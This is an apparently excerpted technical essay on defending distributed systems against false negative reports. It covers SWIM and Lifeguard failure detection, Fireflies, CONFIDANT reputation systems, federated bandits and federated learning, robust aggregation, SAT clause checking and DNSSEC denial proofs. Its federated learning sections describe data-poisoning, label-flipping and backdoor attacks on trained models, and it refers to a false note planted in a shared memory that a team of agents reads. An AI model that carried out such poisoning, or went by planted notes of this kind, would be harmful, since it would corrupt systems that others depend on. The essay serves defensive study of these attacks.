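In 2002, Das, Gupta and Motivala, in *SWIM*, described a protocol in which every computer in a large group keeps a list of the members that are still running. The members check on each other as follows:

1. In each period, a member sends one other member a ping, a short message that calls for a reply.
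2. If no reply arrives in time, it asks a few helpers to ping the same member and pass on any reply. This gets around congestion on the direct path between the two computers.
3. If there is still no reply by the end of the period, the check has failed.

In the basic version, when a member fails a single check, the tester removes it from its list and tells the whole group to do the same. On a network that loses 10% of messages, this would expel a healthy member after about half a minute on average. A ping and its reply both arrive 81% of the time, and the four messages of an indirect check all arrive 66% of the time. With one helper, as in the paper's experiments, a healthy member therefore fails about 0.19 × 0.34 = 6.5% of its checks, or about one in 15, and it is checked every two seconds on average.

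In the refined version, the tester only marks the member as suspected and gossips the suspicion. The suspected member stays on the lists, and others continue to ping it. If it receives the suspicion, it gossips a message that it is alive. Members that don't receive this message before a timeout remove the suspected member and gossip a confirmation that it has failed.

Old suspicions and old replies can still be circulating when a new suspicion starts, so each message carries the accused member's incarnation number. This number starts at zero, and only the accused can raise it. If members suspect it under number 4, a message that it is alive under number 4 has no effect, so the accused has to reply under number 5, which cancels every suspicion numbered 4 or lower. Another member that has just received a ping reply from the accused can report that it is alive, but can't raise the number, so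 its message doesn't cancel the suspicion. A confirmation of failure overrides all other messages, including replies from the accused, whatever their number.

Das and colleagues tested the protocol by having 17 computers join a group one after another while the network dropped 10% of messages. With suspicion, the group settled at 12 members, five short of the full group. Two versions without suspicion settled at two and four members.

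### When the accuser is at fault

Engineers at the software company HashiCorp found that false alarms still disrupted their customers' systems. In *Lifeguard*, Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017) traced many of these alarms to the servers that raised them. An overloaded server reads its messages late, so it treats healthy servers as unresponsive, and it then reads their refutations late too. In a cluster of 100 machines, four overloaded ones caused hundreds of false alarms by healthy members about other healthy members.

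Lifeguard makes three changes to SWIM. In the first, each member keeps a score from 0 to 8 based on signs that it may be slow itself, such as missing replies or having to refute a suspicion. The member multiplies its wait for a reply by the score plus one, so the wait ranges from 0.5 to 4.5 seconds.

In the second, the time allowed for a refutation starts long and shrinks as other members report the same suspicion:

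timeout = max(Min, Max − (Max − Min) × log(C + 1)/log(K + 1))

C is the number of further members whose suspicions have arrived, and K, normally 3, is the value of C at which the timeout reaches its minimum. The timeout shrinks because a member that receives these suspicions on time would probably receive a refutation on time too. For a group of 128 servers with the most cautious settings tested, the timeout falls from 63 seconds to 37, then 21, then 11.

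The third change gets the news to the accused sooner. Any member that pings a suspected member includes the suspicion in the ping.

To test the changes, Dadgar and colleagues repeatedly paused message handling on 1 to 32 of 128 servers and counted the false alarms about the others. The table gives totals across all test settings.

| Version | All false alarms | False alarms raised by healthy members |
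|---|---|---|
| SWIM with suspicion | 339,002 | 1,326 |
| Members allow for their own slowness | 229,574 | 436 |
| Adjustable time for refutation | 10,174 | 89 |
| Accused hears sooner | 318,935 | 591 |
| All three changes | 5,193 | 25 |

Telling the accused sooner more than halved the false alarms raised by healthy members, without requiring extra evidence from the accuser. It did little to reduce alarms raised by slow members, which often read the refutation too late. With all three changes, the median time to detect a real failure stayed at about 12.4 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile rose from 19.4 to 21.2 seconds.

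SWIM and Lifeguard both assume that members are honest, even if they are slow or have bad connections. *Fireflies* (Johansen, Van Renesse and colleagues, 2015) points out that any SWIM member can skip the suspicion stage and announce that another has failed, and recipients remove the accused member at once. Lifeguard changes when members act on an accusation, but any member can still make one. Its adjustable timeout could even help liars, because four of them accusing the same server could cut its time to reply from 63 seconds to 11.

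### Limiting who may accuse

The first version of Fireflies, presented in *Fireflies* (Johansen, Allavena and van Renesse, 2006), is designed for groups with malicious members and restricts who may accuse whom. A trusted authority gives each member a certified identity to stop an attacker from joining under many names. Members sign their messages so that nobody can forge an accusation or a reply.

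The protocol places all members on several rings, in a different order on each. It computes each position by hashing the member's identity and the ring's number, which produces a number that looks random, so members can't choose their neighbors. On each ring, a member monitors the next live member and may accuse only that one. Every recipient can work out the order and discards accusations from any member other than the one assigned to monitor the accused. As in the rule that Louck and colleagues proposed for tool catalogues, an accusation counts only if the accuser is entitled to make it.

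Each member also circulates a signed, numbered note to show that it is alive. An accusation must refer to the accused member's latest note. The accused replies by issuing a new note, which cancels every accusation that refers to the old one. The others wait 2Δ before removing the accused, where Δ is an upper limit on how long a message normally takes to reach everyone, because the accusation may need one Δ to reach the accused and the reply another to reach the group. In the 2015 simulations Δ was 2.5 minutes, so the accused had five minutes to answer, and a crashed member stayed on the lists for at least that long.

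Replies keep an honest member on the lists, but a liar could accuse it repeatedly and flood the network with accusations and replies. Fireflies therefore lets members switch off some of their monitors, but not all, because then nobody could report a real crash. With k = 2t + 1 rings, a member has 2t + 1 monitors and may switch off t. If no more than t are malicious, it can switch off every liar. Even if it switches off t honest monitors by mistake, at least one honest monitor remains. With seven rings, for example, a member can cope with three malicious monitors.

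This protection fails for a member if most of its monitors are malicious. Let p be the probability that a live member is malicious, and assume that it is below one half. Johansen and colleagues proved in 2015 that

P(most of a member's monitors are malicious) ≤ exp(−k(1 − 2p)²/(4p + 2)).

The chance that a member is unprotected falls exponentially as rings are added, so the number of rings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the group's size. In a group of 1,000 where 10% of members are malicious, the formula gives 27 rings to keep the expected number of unprotected members below one. This bound is loose, and an exact calculation shows that nine rings are enough. An unprotected member can still answer each accusation, but it can't stop the accusations.

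Liars may also refuse to pass the answers on. Fireflies also uses its rings to assign gossip partners, so that honest members very probably stay connected to each other. It has no remedy if the network itself splits. In one trial on machines around the world, two members in China lost contact with the rest and formed their own group.

The simulated attackers either accused members at every opportunity and withheld their replies, or tried to keep crashed members on the lists by never reporting them. No attack succeeded in the 2006 simulations, in which up to 20% of members were malicious. In the 2015 simulations, members' lists agreed at the end of every run with 10% attackers, but disagreed at the end of some runs with 20%. The researchers had configured the system for exactly 20% attackers, which left no margin for crashes and mistakes among the honest members.

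Attackers also gained new neighbors to accuse whenever the membership changed. In a trial on 376 machines, they made few accusations most of the time, because their targets had disabled them. Their accusations rose when the researchers shut down a quarter of the machines and again when they restarted those machines.

### Claims that a reply can't settle

A member can disprove a claim that it is dead by sending any fresh signed message, but such a message can't disprove a claim that the member cheats, because a cheating member could send one too.

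The false note about bulk export is closer to the first case, since one successful export would refute it. But an export tool doesn't read the store and can't dispute the note. A team could instead have the database server run a small test export and publish the result whenever someone posts a failure note. The team would then depend on whoever runs the server to report failures honestly. This also works only for actions that are safe to test.

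In mobile ad hoc networks, devices pass on each other's messages without a base station. Forwarding uses up battery, so a device gains by sending its own messages and dropping everyone else's. *Performance Analysis of the CONFIDANT Protocol* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2002) describes a system that spreads warnings about such devices. Each device listens to check whether its neighbor passes messages on. If the neighbor fails too often, the device stops routing messages through it, refuses to forward messages for it and warns other devices.

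A recipient acts on a warning if it fully trusts the sender, or if several partly trusted senders report the same thing and its trust in them adds up to full trust in one sender. It gives the most weight to its own experience and the least to reports. In simulations where up to 60% of devices refused to forward messages, the network performed almost as well as one without such devices. None of the simulated devices sent false warnings.

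CONFIDANT spreads warnings quickly but gives accused devices no chance to respond. *A Robust Reputation System for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2003) acknowledges that CONFIDANT is vulnerable to false accusations from one trusted device or from enough devices working together. An honest device is also harder to clear once it has been excluded, because its neighbors have fewer chances to see it forward messages.

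### Spreading only praise

CORE, a system by Michiardi and Molva, prevents false accusations from spreading by letting devices share only positive reports. According to Buchegger and Le Boudec, each device combines these reports with its own observations, which may be negative. A device can therefore give a neighbor a bad rating but can't share that rating with others.

If devices can share only praise, true accusations can't spread either. Each device has to discover a cheat for itself, so the cheat can exploit one neighbor after another. Accomplices can also praise the cheat. A device relying only on other devices' reports can't distinguish a cheat from a newcomer, since neither has earned any praise.

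Another design, by Paul and Westhoff, allows accusations but requires several devices to make the same one. If only one does, the others accuse that device instead. This discourages false accusations, but it also discourages honest devices from being the first to report misbehavior.

### Comparing a report with what the receiver believes

Buchegger and Le Boudec's 2003 system uses reports of both good and bad behavior but ignores those that differ too much from the receiver's existing estimate. For each neighbor, a device keeps one count of misbehavior and one of correct behavior. Both start at 1, and older observations gradually lose weight. The neighbor's rating is the misbehavior count divided by the sum of the two counts.

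Devices publish only what they have observed themselves. A device that receives a report compares the reported misbehavior rate with its own current rating. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the report fails this deviation test. The receiver then lowers its trust in the sender, and it ignores the report unless it already trusted the sender. If it accepts the report, it adds a small fraction of the reported counts to its own.

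In simulations, reports considerably sped up the detection of misbehaving devices, even when half of the devices published the reverse of their real ratings. When the test was used, the number of devices wrongly classified as misbehaving changed little as the share of devices publishing false ratings rose from 10% to 90%.

However, the test can delay true warnings. When a reliable device starts to misbehave, the first witness's report contradicts what everyone else believes. Neighbors may ignore the report and trust the witness less. Buchegger and Le Boudec recognized this problem and decided that devices should not punish distrusted senders in any other way.

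The test can also miss a lie told in stages, because the receiver's rating includes reports it accepted earlier as well as its own experience. Suppose a device has counted 2 cases of misbehavior and 18 of correct behavior, which gives a rating of 10%, and the threshold is 50 percentage points. A report of 90% misbehavior would fail. A report of 550 cases in 1,000 observations would pass, and at the weight of one tenth used in the simulations, it would raise the rating to 57 out of 120, or 47.5%. The liar could then report 96% and pass, raising the rating to about 70%. The simulated liars only reversed their ratings, so the experiments don't show how well the system would resist lies told in stages.

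A device that others wrongly exclude can be readmitted, but only slowly. A neighbor with no new observations of the device periodically shrinks both counts by the same proportion. This leaves the rating unchanged, so the device stays excluded, but any new evidence will count for more. That evidence has to come from neighbors that still send messages through the device. Some may still do so, because each device keeps its own ratings and doesn't have to adopt the others' ratings.

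## Federated learning and elimination by a central server

When gossiping devices judge one another, each device decides separately whether to accept a false report, and one that rejects it can keep using the accused device. In federated learning, a central server combines the reports of all the participants, called clients, and sends them all the same result, so a false report that changes the result affects every client at once.

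Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its phone keyboard, Gboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. Training runs in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, which changes the numbers.
3. Each client sends the server its update, the difference between the new numbers and the old ones.
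4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and starts the next round with the result.

In symbols, step 4 is

G<sub>t</sub> = G<sub>t−1</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i,t</sub>,

where G<sub>t</sub> is the model after round t, u<sub>i,t</sub> is the update from client i, and w<sub>i</sub> is that client's share of the data used in the round. This is federated averaging. The server never sees the data, so it can't check an update against the examples behind it.

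### How one report becomes a ban for everyone

In a federated bandit problem, clients send the server their average reward from each option instead of model updates. Suppose ten clients test the same options, and the best option has an average reward of 0.80 and the second-best 0.75. Nine clients report 0.80 for the best option, and a malicious tenth reports 0. The average of the ten reports is 0.72, so the best option looks worse than the second-best.

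Many federated algorithms save effort by elimination. The server drops option k from the list that clients may try when

U<sub>k</sub> + E ≤ U<sub>top</sub> − E,

where U<sub>k</sub> is the combined estimate for k, U<sub>top</sub> is the highest estimate for any option, and E is an allowance for chance error that shrinks as data comes in. In the example, the best option goes once E falls to 0.015. More honest data only makes the server surer of the wrong number. After that, no client tries the option, so no client can send a report that would bring it back. The median of the ten reports is 0.80, and a server that used it would have kept the option.

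A single lying client has less influence in a larger group. With 100 clients, one report of 0 lowers the best option's average only to 0.792. But five lying clients can still put a rival option ahead if they also report 1 for it, because the rival then averages 0.7625 and the best option 0.76. These figures assume that the server rejects impossible values. If it doesn't, one client can lower the average by any amount by reporting a large enough loss. *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* (Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin, 2022) uses this case to show that recruiting more clients doesn't protect a server that averages reports.

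### A median with a wider margin

*Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) presents an elimination method that very probably never drops the best option, provided fewer than half of the agents are malicious. In a linear bandit, d numbers describe each option, such as a restaurant's price, distance and noise level. The average reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with unknown weights that are the same for every agent. Trying one restaurant therefore gives information about the others, but it also means that an agent that sends false weights makes a false claim about every option.

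The method works in phases:

1. From the options still on the list, the server works out which ones to try, and how often, to get precise estimates for all of them from few trials. It divides the trials among the M agents.
2. Each agent makes its trials, estimates the weights and sends them to the server.
3. For each option, the server calculates the reward that each agent's weights imply, and takes the median.
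4. The server drops every option whose median is more than 2γ below the highest, then starts a new phase that aims for twice the precision.

The threshold is γ = C(1 + α√M)ε, where α is the malicious share, M is the number of agents, ε is the phase's target precision and C is a constant. Without malicious agents it would be Cε. The factor 1 + α√M is needed because malicious agents can shift even a median. If they all report low values, the median becomes one of the lower honest reports. Each agent makes only 1/M of the trials, so its estimate is about √M times as noisy as the group's, and malicious agents can shift the median by roughly α times that noise. With 100 agents, ten of them malicious, the threshold doubles. The server then keeps bad options for longer to avoid dropping the best one by mistake.

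Over T rounds, the regret of each honest agent is of order

(α + 1/√M)√(dT),

ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with √(dT) for an agent working alone. With 100 agents and ten liars, the factor in front is 0.2. With a million agents and the same share of liars it is still 0.101, because extra agents reduce only the second term. These bounds grow faster than the log T bounds for gossip because they hold however small the gap between the options is.

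Mitra and colleagues also proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They constructed two problems with two options each, where the better option in one is the worse option in the other. The two options differ by so little, on the order of α/√T, that malicious agents can make the reports statistically identical in both problems. The server therefore can't distinguish the two problems, and in at least one of them it loses on the order of α√T, however many agents it has. The proof covers methods that give every agent the same action in each round, and it leaves open whether the loss must also grow with d. In these hard cases the options are nearly equal, so picking the worse one loses little in any single round.

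In simulations with 50 options, none with a true average reward above 1, malicious agents subtracted 5 from high rewards and added 5 to low ones. When 10% of agents did this, regret under a version that used averages grew in proportion to time, as it does when a group settles permanently on a bad option. Under the median version, the growth slowed over time.

### When honest clients disagree

Mitra and colleagues assume that an option is worth the same to every agent, but Demirel and colleagues do not. In one of their examples, a base station uses reports from devices in different places to look for the radio channel that works best on average across its area. Each device measures its own reception correctly, but the measurements differ from place to place.

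Their server divides the clients at random into groups, averages the reports within each group, and takes the median of the group averages. With ten clients, two of them malicious, it might form five groups. The malicious clients can corrupt at most two groups, so the other three control the median. The method tolerates any malicious share below one half, but the server needs an upper limit on that share in advance.

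Large groups would average out the differences between honest clients, but they would also make it likelier that a group contains a liar. The groups therefore have to stay small however many clients the server recruits, and this leaves a margin of error that more data can't remove:

ω = 8σ<sub>c</sub> √(log 2 · (4η − 1) / (B(2η − 1))).

Here σ<sub>c</sub> measures how much honest clients differ, B is the number of clients per group, and η is the share of groups guaranteed to contain no liars. The method promises to eliminate only options that are worse than the best by more than ω plus a small chosen amount. For the K options overall, the group's regret beyond that margin is of order

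Σ<sub>k</sub> log(KT/δ)/(Δ<sub>k</sub> − ω)

plus the cost of communication. The sum runs over the options outside the margin, Δ<sub>k</sub> is how far option k falls short of the best, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

In the experiments, σ<sub>c</sub> was 0.01, but with 20% malicious clients ω came to 0.139, so the options worth 0.80 and 0.75 in the earlier example would both have stayed on the list. Much of this margin comes from conservative bounds in the proof. If the differences between clients follow a normal distribution, 20% of clients lying in the same direction can shift the median of a very large group by only about 0.003. But no method can bring the error to zero, because malicious clients can always send reports that make the combined set look as if it came from an honest population with slightly different averages.

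One experiment directly tests false negative reports. Ten options had rewards between 0.40 and 0.95, and the malicious clients reported 0 to 0.1 for the best three and told the truth about the rest. When 20% of clients were malicious, a server that averaged the reports still did well, with lower regret than the median method. At 25%, it eliminated all three good options and settled on an inferior one, because the best option's average report had fallen from about 0.77 to about 0.73, below the 0.75 of the best inferior option. When the malicious clients also exaggerated the rewards of the inferior options, 20% was enough to make the averaging server fail. The median method eliminated all the inferior options in each of these tests.

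### Teaching a model not to see dogs

False updates can make a neural network stop giving a particular answer, even though it has no list of options to strike an entry from. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) trained a model to sort small pictures into ten classes, including dogs and cats. Five of the 50 participants took part in each of 200 rounds. The malicious participants relabeled their dog pictures as cats and otherwise followed the rules. The table shows the fall in recall, the share of dog pictures that the model labels correctly.

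| Malicious participants | Fall in recall for dogs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

At 40%, the model recognized no dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs made up a tenth of the test pictures, so failing on all of them should have lowered accuracy by about seven points. The drop was probably smaller because the model no longer mistook cats for dogs. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would see a slightly worse model, much as the operator of Noor and Jiang's poisoned defense would have seen a healthy one.

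Tolpegin and colleagues found that a poisoned model could still become accurate if the poisoning stopped early in training, and that attackers did the most harm by participating often in later rounds. Honest participants keep training on correctly labeled dogs whatever the current model predicts, so evidence against the error keeps arriving. When the server eliminates an option, however, evidence about that option stops arriving, so a mistaken elimination is not corrected in this way.

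### Demoting an item

Recommender systems are closer to the case of an eliminated option, because their recommendations affect the data they receive. If a false update pushes a film down the rankings, fewer people see and rate it, so honest ratings may take a long time to correct the error.

Researchers who study ordinary recommenders, which collect everyone's ratings in one place, call this a nuke attack. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) describes tests in which fake users gave a popular film the lowest rating, 1. The number of fake ratings was 10% to 20% of the number of real ones. This would lower a real average of 4.5 to about 4.2 at 10% and 3.9 at 20%. In one version the fake users also gave top marks to the other films they rated.

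There is little evidence on demotion in federated recommenders. The targeted attacks listed in *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) promote items, which is the more profitable goal. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, 2024) mentions both goals but studies promotion. Its attack pushed a chosen item to a large share of real users without knowledge of their ratings or the server's averaging rule. *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* (2023) lists removing a good item from a user's recommendations as a possible goal, but its experiment on a full recommender tested forcing an item in. Still, any item an attacker forces into a list of ten recommendations pushes another one out.

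### Rules that replace the average

Several rules limit what one client can do to a neural network. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compare the main ones:

- The median rule takes the median of the clients' updates separately for each weight in the model.
- The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. It deletes the m highest and m lowest values, where m is the assumed number of malicious clients, and averages the rest.
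- Krum looks at whole updates. It measures how far each one is from its nearest neighbors and keeps only the update with the smallest total squared distance. Multi-Krum repeats this to select several updates and averages them.
- Norm-bounding keeps every update but shrinks those above a set size.

The first three treat unusual updates as suspicious. Suppose ten hospitals train a diagnostic model together, and only one sees patients with a certain rare disease. For a weight that matters in diagnosing this disease, that hospital sends 0.9 and the other nine send 0.1. The average is 0.18, but the median, the trimmed mean with m = 1 and Krum all give 0.1, as they would if the 0.9 were false. The same arithmetic that protected the best option from one false report here discards the only update from a hospital with experience of the disease, so the model may never learn to diagnose it.

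Differences between honest clients also make attacks harder to detect. An attack called Little Is Enough takes the average of the honest updates and adds a small multiple of their standard deviation to each weight. The more the honest clients differ, the further the attacker can move from the average without standing out. So an honest majority isn't always enough. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) cites an earlier guarantee that also requires κB² < 1, where B measures how strongly honest clients' updates disagree and κ measures how far the combining rule's result can be from the honest average.

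Shejwalkar and colleagues compared what the rules cost when 1,000 clients with uneven data trained a model on the same ten-class picture set.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm-bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum performs so badly largely because it discards all but one update per round. Multi-Krum averages several updates and recovers nearly all of the loss. Most of the other rules barely reduce overall accuracy, but that is a poor guide here, as it was for the missing dogs, because a rule could filter out every client with a rare kind of data and lose only a fraction of a point.

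Privacy protections can also make it harder for the server to defend against poisoned updates. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server can't compute their median.

### How strong are realistic attacks?

Many early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that this was unrealistic for large systems. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only falsify training data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and writes the updates directly (model poisoning). They developed stronger attacks than those in earlier papers and tested them within these limits against plain averaging of client updates.

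| Task | No attack | False data, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Classifying pictures (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Classifying shoppers (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that federated learning is highly robust in practice. That is fair for false data, but a ten-point loss of accuracy to one malicious client in 10,000 is significant. The conclusion has stronger support when the server uses a simple defense such as norm-bounding, since accuracy then usually fell by less than one point even with 1% of clients malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues also point out that small losses can matter because they are hard to notice. For example, a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it could have reached 85%.

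Their experiments cover only untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on everything. Researchers disagree about whether these are more harmful than targeted attacks, which aim at selected inputs. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) calls targeted attacks much weaker because they affect fewer cases, and *XFED* (2026) also treats untargeted attacks as more severe. *Spattack* (2025), which is about recommenders, considers targeted attacks typically more harmful because they can go unnoticed. Its view seems right for false prohibitions, since an attacker who wants a group to avoid one good option gains nothing by damaging the rest.

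Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, retested targeted backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions. A backdoor makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. The server picked ten of 100 clients at random each round, between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious, and clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. Earlier tests had often guaranteed the attackers a place in every round. With random selection, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients to get at least four of the ten places in 99% of rounds.

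Under these conditions, attacks that had looked almost uniformly strong gave very uneven results. On a set of hospital records, one attack stayed effective while three others did poorly. One of those three reached a high success rate on shopping data, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, so an operator would have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on pictures and text. Chen and colleagues used no defenses, which is also realistic, because only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they list offer a rule designed to resist poisoning.

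*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes coordinated clients that severely reduced a model's accuracy while the server's defenses classified them as honest. This shows that detection can fail, but not that anyone could take over enough clients to try the attack in a large system. Comparisons are also difficult because, according to *SoK* (2025), most studies look at either false data or false updates and seldom test both in the same way.

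Much of the reassurance applies only to large groups. It is implausible that 20% of a billion phones would be malicious, but in a team of five agents, 20% is just one agent. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider small federations, of up to 100 banks or hospitals, and argue that model poisoning is unlikely there because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. A team of agents that read untrusted web pages has neither protection.

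### No sentence to delete

The false note about bulk export is a sentence, so someone can find it, see who wrote it and delete it. In a model trained by federated averaging, the error of classifying dogs as cats is spread over many weights that also help the model recognize other things, so nobody can find it by reading the weights. An operator has to suspect a problem with dogs in particular and test the model on them.

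Even if the server knows who sent a false update, it can't reliably repair the model by subtracting that update, because later updates were responses to it. Suppose the right value for a weight is 1.0 and a false update lowers it to 0.7. Over the next rounds, updates from honest clients correct part of the error and raise the weight to 0.9. If the server then reverses the false update by adding 0.3, the weight becomes 1.2, which is further from the right value than 0.9 was.

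The reliable remedy is to restore a copy of the model from before the attack and retrain it without the attacker, which requires all the honest clients to repeat their work. A method called FedRecover tries to avoid this by using the server's records of past updates. In tests cited by Chen and colleagues, it works very well on simple images of digits and clothes but performs worse on more varied ones. It also needs each client's individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

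One advantage of storing knowledge in weights rather than notes is that honest training can weaken a false update, while a false note stays unchanged until someone removes it. *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* attributes a slight drop in its attack's performance to honest clients partly overwriting the attack. Honest training helps only if some honest clients have data on the subject and the server doesn't filter those clients out as unusual. A bandit server's list of eliminated options is easier to repair than a neural network, since an operator can read the list and put an option back.

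## Prohibitions that carry their own proof

An operator can restore an eliminated option only after learning that the elimination was a mistake. Most of the defenses described so far test a negative claim indirectly, by who sent it, how many members agree or how far it departs from other reports. A receiver would not need these clues if the claim came with evidence that was much easier to check than to find. Some negative claims come with such evidence, and the clearest examples are from programs that solve logic problems.

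### Clauses that rule out part of a search

A SAT solver, which engineers use to look for faults in circuits and software, is a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. The clause "x or y" therefore rules out every assignment in which x and y are both false.

When a SAT solver's choices lead to a contradiction, it finds the choices responsible and records a clause forbidding that combination. Parallel solvers share these clauses so that none searches a region another has ruled out. Schreiber (2024), in *Trusted Scalable SAT Solving with On-The-Fly LRAT Checking*, identifies this sharing as the main reason that MallobSat, a leading solver for large clusters, benefits from more processors.

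A false clause can do as much damage as a false prohibition. Consider a formula with two clauses:

1. x or y
2. not x or y

Both clauses hold whenever y is true, so the formula has two solutions, one for each value of x. Suppose a solver shares the new clause "y". To check it, the receiver assumes that y is false. Then x must be true to satisfy clause 1 and false to satisfy clause 2. This contradiction proves that y is true, so the receiver can safely rule out every assignment in which y is false.

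Now suppose a faulty solver shares "not y". The receiver assumes that y is true, finds that both clauses already hold, and reaches no contradiction, so it rejects the new clause. If it had accepted the clause unchecked, it would have ruled out both solutions and reported that the formula had none.

In a real problem, the hard part is finding which earlier clauses produce the contradiction. The LRAT proof format requires the sender to list them in order, so the list for "y" would be 1, 2. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains that the checker then doesn't have to search for these clauses, which keeps it small enough for engineers to verify. The older DRAT format omits the list. When Schreiber tested a parallel solver that uses DRAT, 32 of 97 proof checks ran out of time.

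A true clause with the wrong list also fails the check. Rejecting it only leads to extra searching, whereas accepting a false clause can make the agents miss the answer.

### Checking while the search runs

A shared clause may depend on a long chain of earlier clauses that the receiver has never seen. To avoid sending the whole chain, Schreiber gave each solver its own checker program, which examines each new clause as soon as the solver derives it. If the clause passes, the checker attaches a 128-bit code computed from the clause and a secret key that all the checkers hold. The receiving checker recomputes the code and accepts the clause if the codes match, without repeating the derivation.

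One check is enough because a clause that follows from the formula is valid for every solver working on that formula. The code also covers the formula, so a clause from one problem fails the check in another. The note about bulk export has no such protection, because its text doesn't limit it to the time when the server was restarting.

The scope of a clause matters more when the formula changes during the search. Suppose a user adds a third clause, "not x", to the example. Solvers that have received it can rule out x, but x can still be true for solvers working on the first two clauses. In *Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving*, Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues (2026) therefore include the formula's version in the code. A checker accepts clauses from its own version or an earlier one, but not a later one. Earlier clauses stay valid because adding a requirement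 never creates new solutions.

Checking during the run adds much less time than combining every solver's records into one proof and checking it afterwards. The table gives the time added to unchecked solving.

| Method | Problems | Processor cores | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined proof, checked afterwards | 2023 competition | 76 | 233% (median) |
| One combined proof, checked afterwards | 2023 competition | 1,216 | about 657% (median, estimated) |
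| Checking during the run, 2024 version | 2023 competition | 76 to 2,432 | 37–42% (median) |
| Checking during the run, 2026 version | 2024 competition | 1,216 | 25% (mean) |
| Checking during the run, 2026 version | Changing formulas | 76 to 1,216 | below 33% (median) |

The 2026 version may look faster partly because the researchers used different problems and the solvers shared fewer clauses. The slowdown was also larger for some kinds of work, such as software-verification problems with about 2,600 small queries each, where checking reduced the number solved within five minutes from 397 to 371 of 415. Checking also used about 60% more memory in the 2024 tests and 32% more in 2026, after the researchers compressed the stored clauses.

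This design protects well against bugs and corrupted messages. When Schreiber altered clauses in transit, the checkers reported an error and the search stopped. It protects less well against a malicious member, since Schreiber and colleagues assume that nobody is attacking the system. A member that copied the secret key from its own checker could attach a valid code to any false clause. Receivers could guard against this by demanding the full derivation of every clause, but Schreiber and colleagues consider the overhead too high in practice. Even without the key, a member could halt the search by sending one clause with an invalid code.

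Proofs of this kind also apply only to the formula given to the solver. *Happy Ending* (2024) used a SAT solver to prove that every set of 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, contains the corners of an empty hexagon. The solver sent each step to a verified checker as it ran, which added little to the running time. The researchers still had to check separately that their simplifications of the problem were correct and that their list of cases was complete, because a correct proof about the wrong formula would not have proved anything about hexagons.

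### Proof that a name does not exist

The internet's naming system, DNS, translates names such as a.example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A program called a resolver looks up a name by asking a server that holds the owner's records. In ordinary DNS, an attacker on the network can forge a reply that a name doesn't exist, making a working site unreachable. An extension called DNSSEC guards against forged replies with digital signatures. The owner signs the records with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key.

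*Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) explains why signing a denial is harder than signing an address. Too many names don't exist for the owner to sign a separate denial for each in advance. A single signed denial for all of them would be dangerous, because an attacker could record it and replay it when someone asked for a real name. Servers could sign each denial on request, but hardware was too slow for this when the system was designed, and every server would have needed the private key.

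DNSSEC instead signs the gaps between names. Suppose a.example.org and d.example.org exist, with no name between them alphabetically. The owner signs a record stating that the next name after a.example.org is d.example.org. When a resolver requests b.example.org, the server returns this record. The resolver verifies the signature, checks that b falls between a and d, and treats the name as nonexistent. An attacker can replay the record when someone requests c.example.org, but that does no harm because c doesn't exist either. If the attacker replays it for d.example.org, the resolver rejects it because d is one end of the gap.

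The signed gap applies only to absent names, whereas an attacker could use a general denial, like an overbroad prohibition, against anything. Signed gaps reduce privacy, because an outsider can follow them from name to name and list all the owner's names. A later version, NSEC3, makes this harder by hashing the names.

The method depends on someone having a complete list. A shared memory could use it to prove that it holds no record of a successful bulk export, but not that no bulk export has ever succeeded. The list can also be wrong. The messaging company Slack tried to turn on DNSSEC in September 2021, and the attempt led to an outage that affected fewer than 1% of its users for 24 hours, according to Slack's *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers*.

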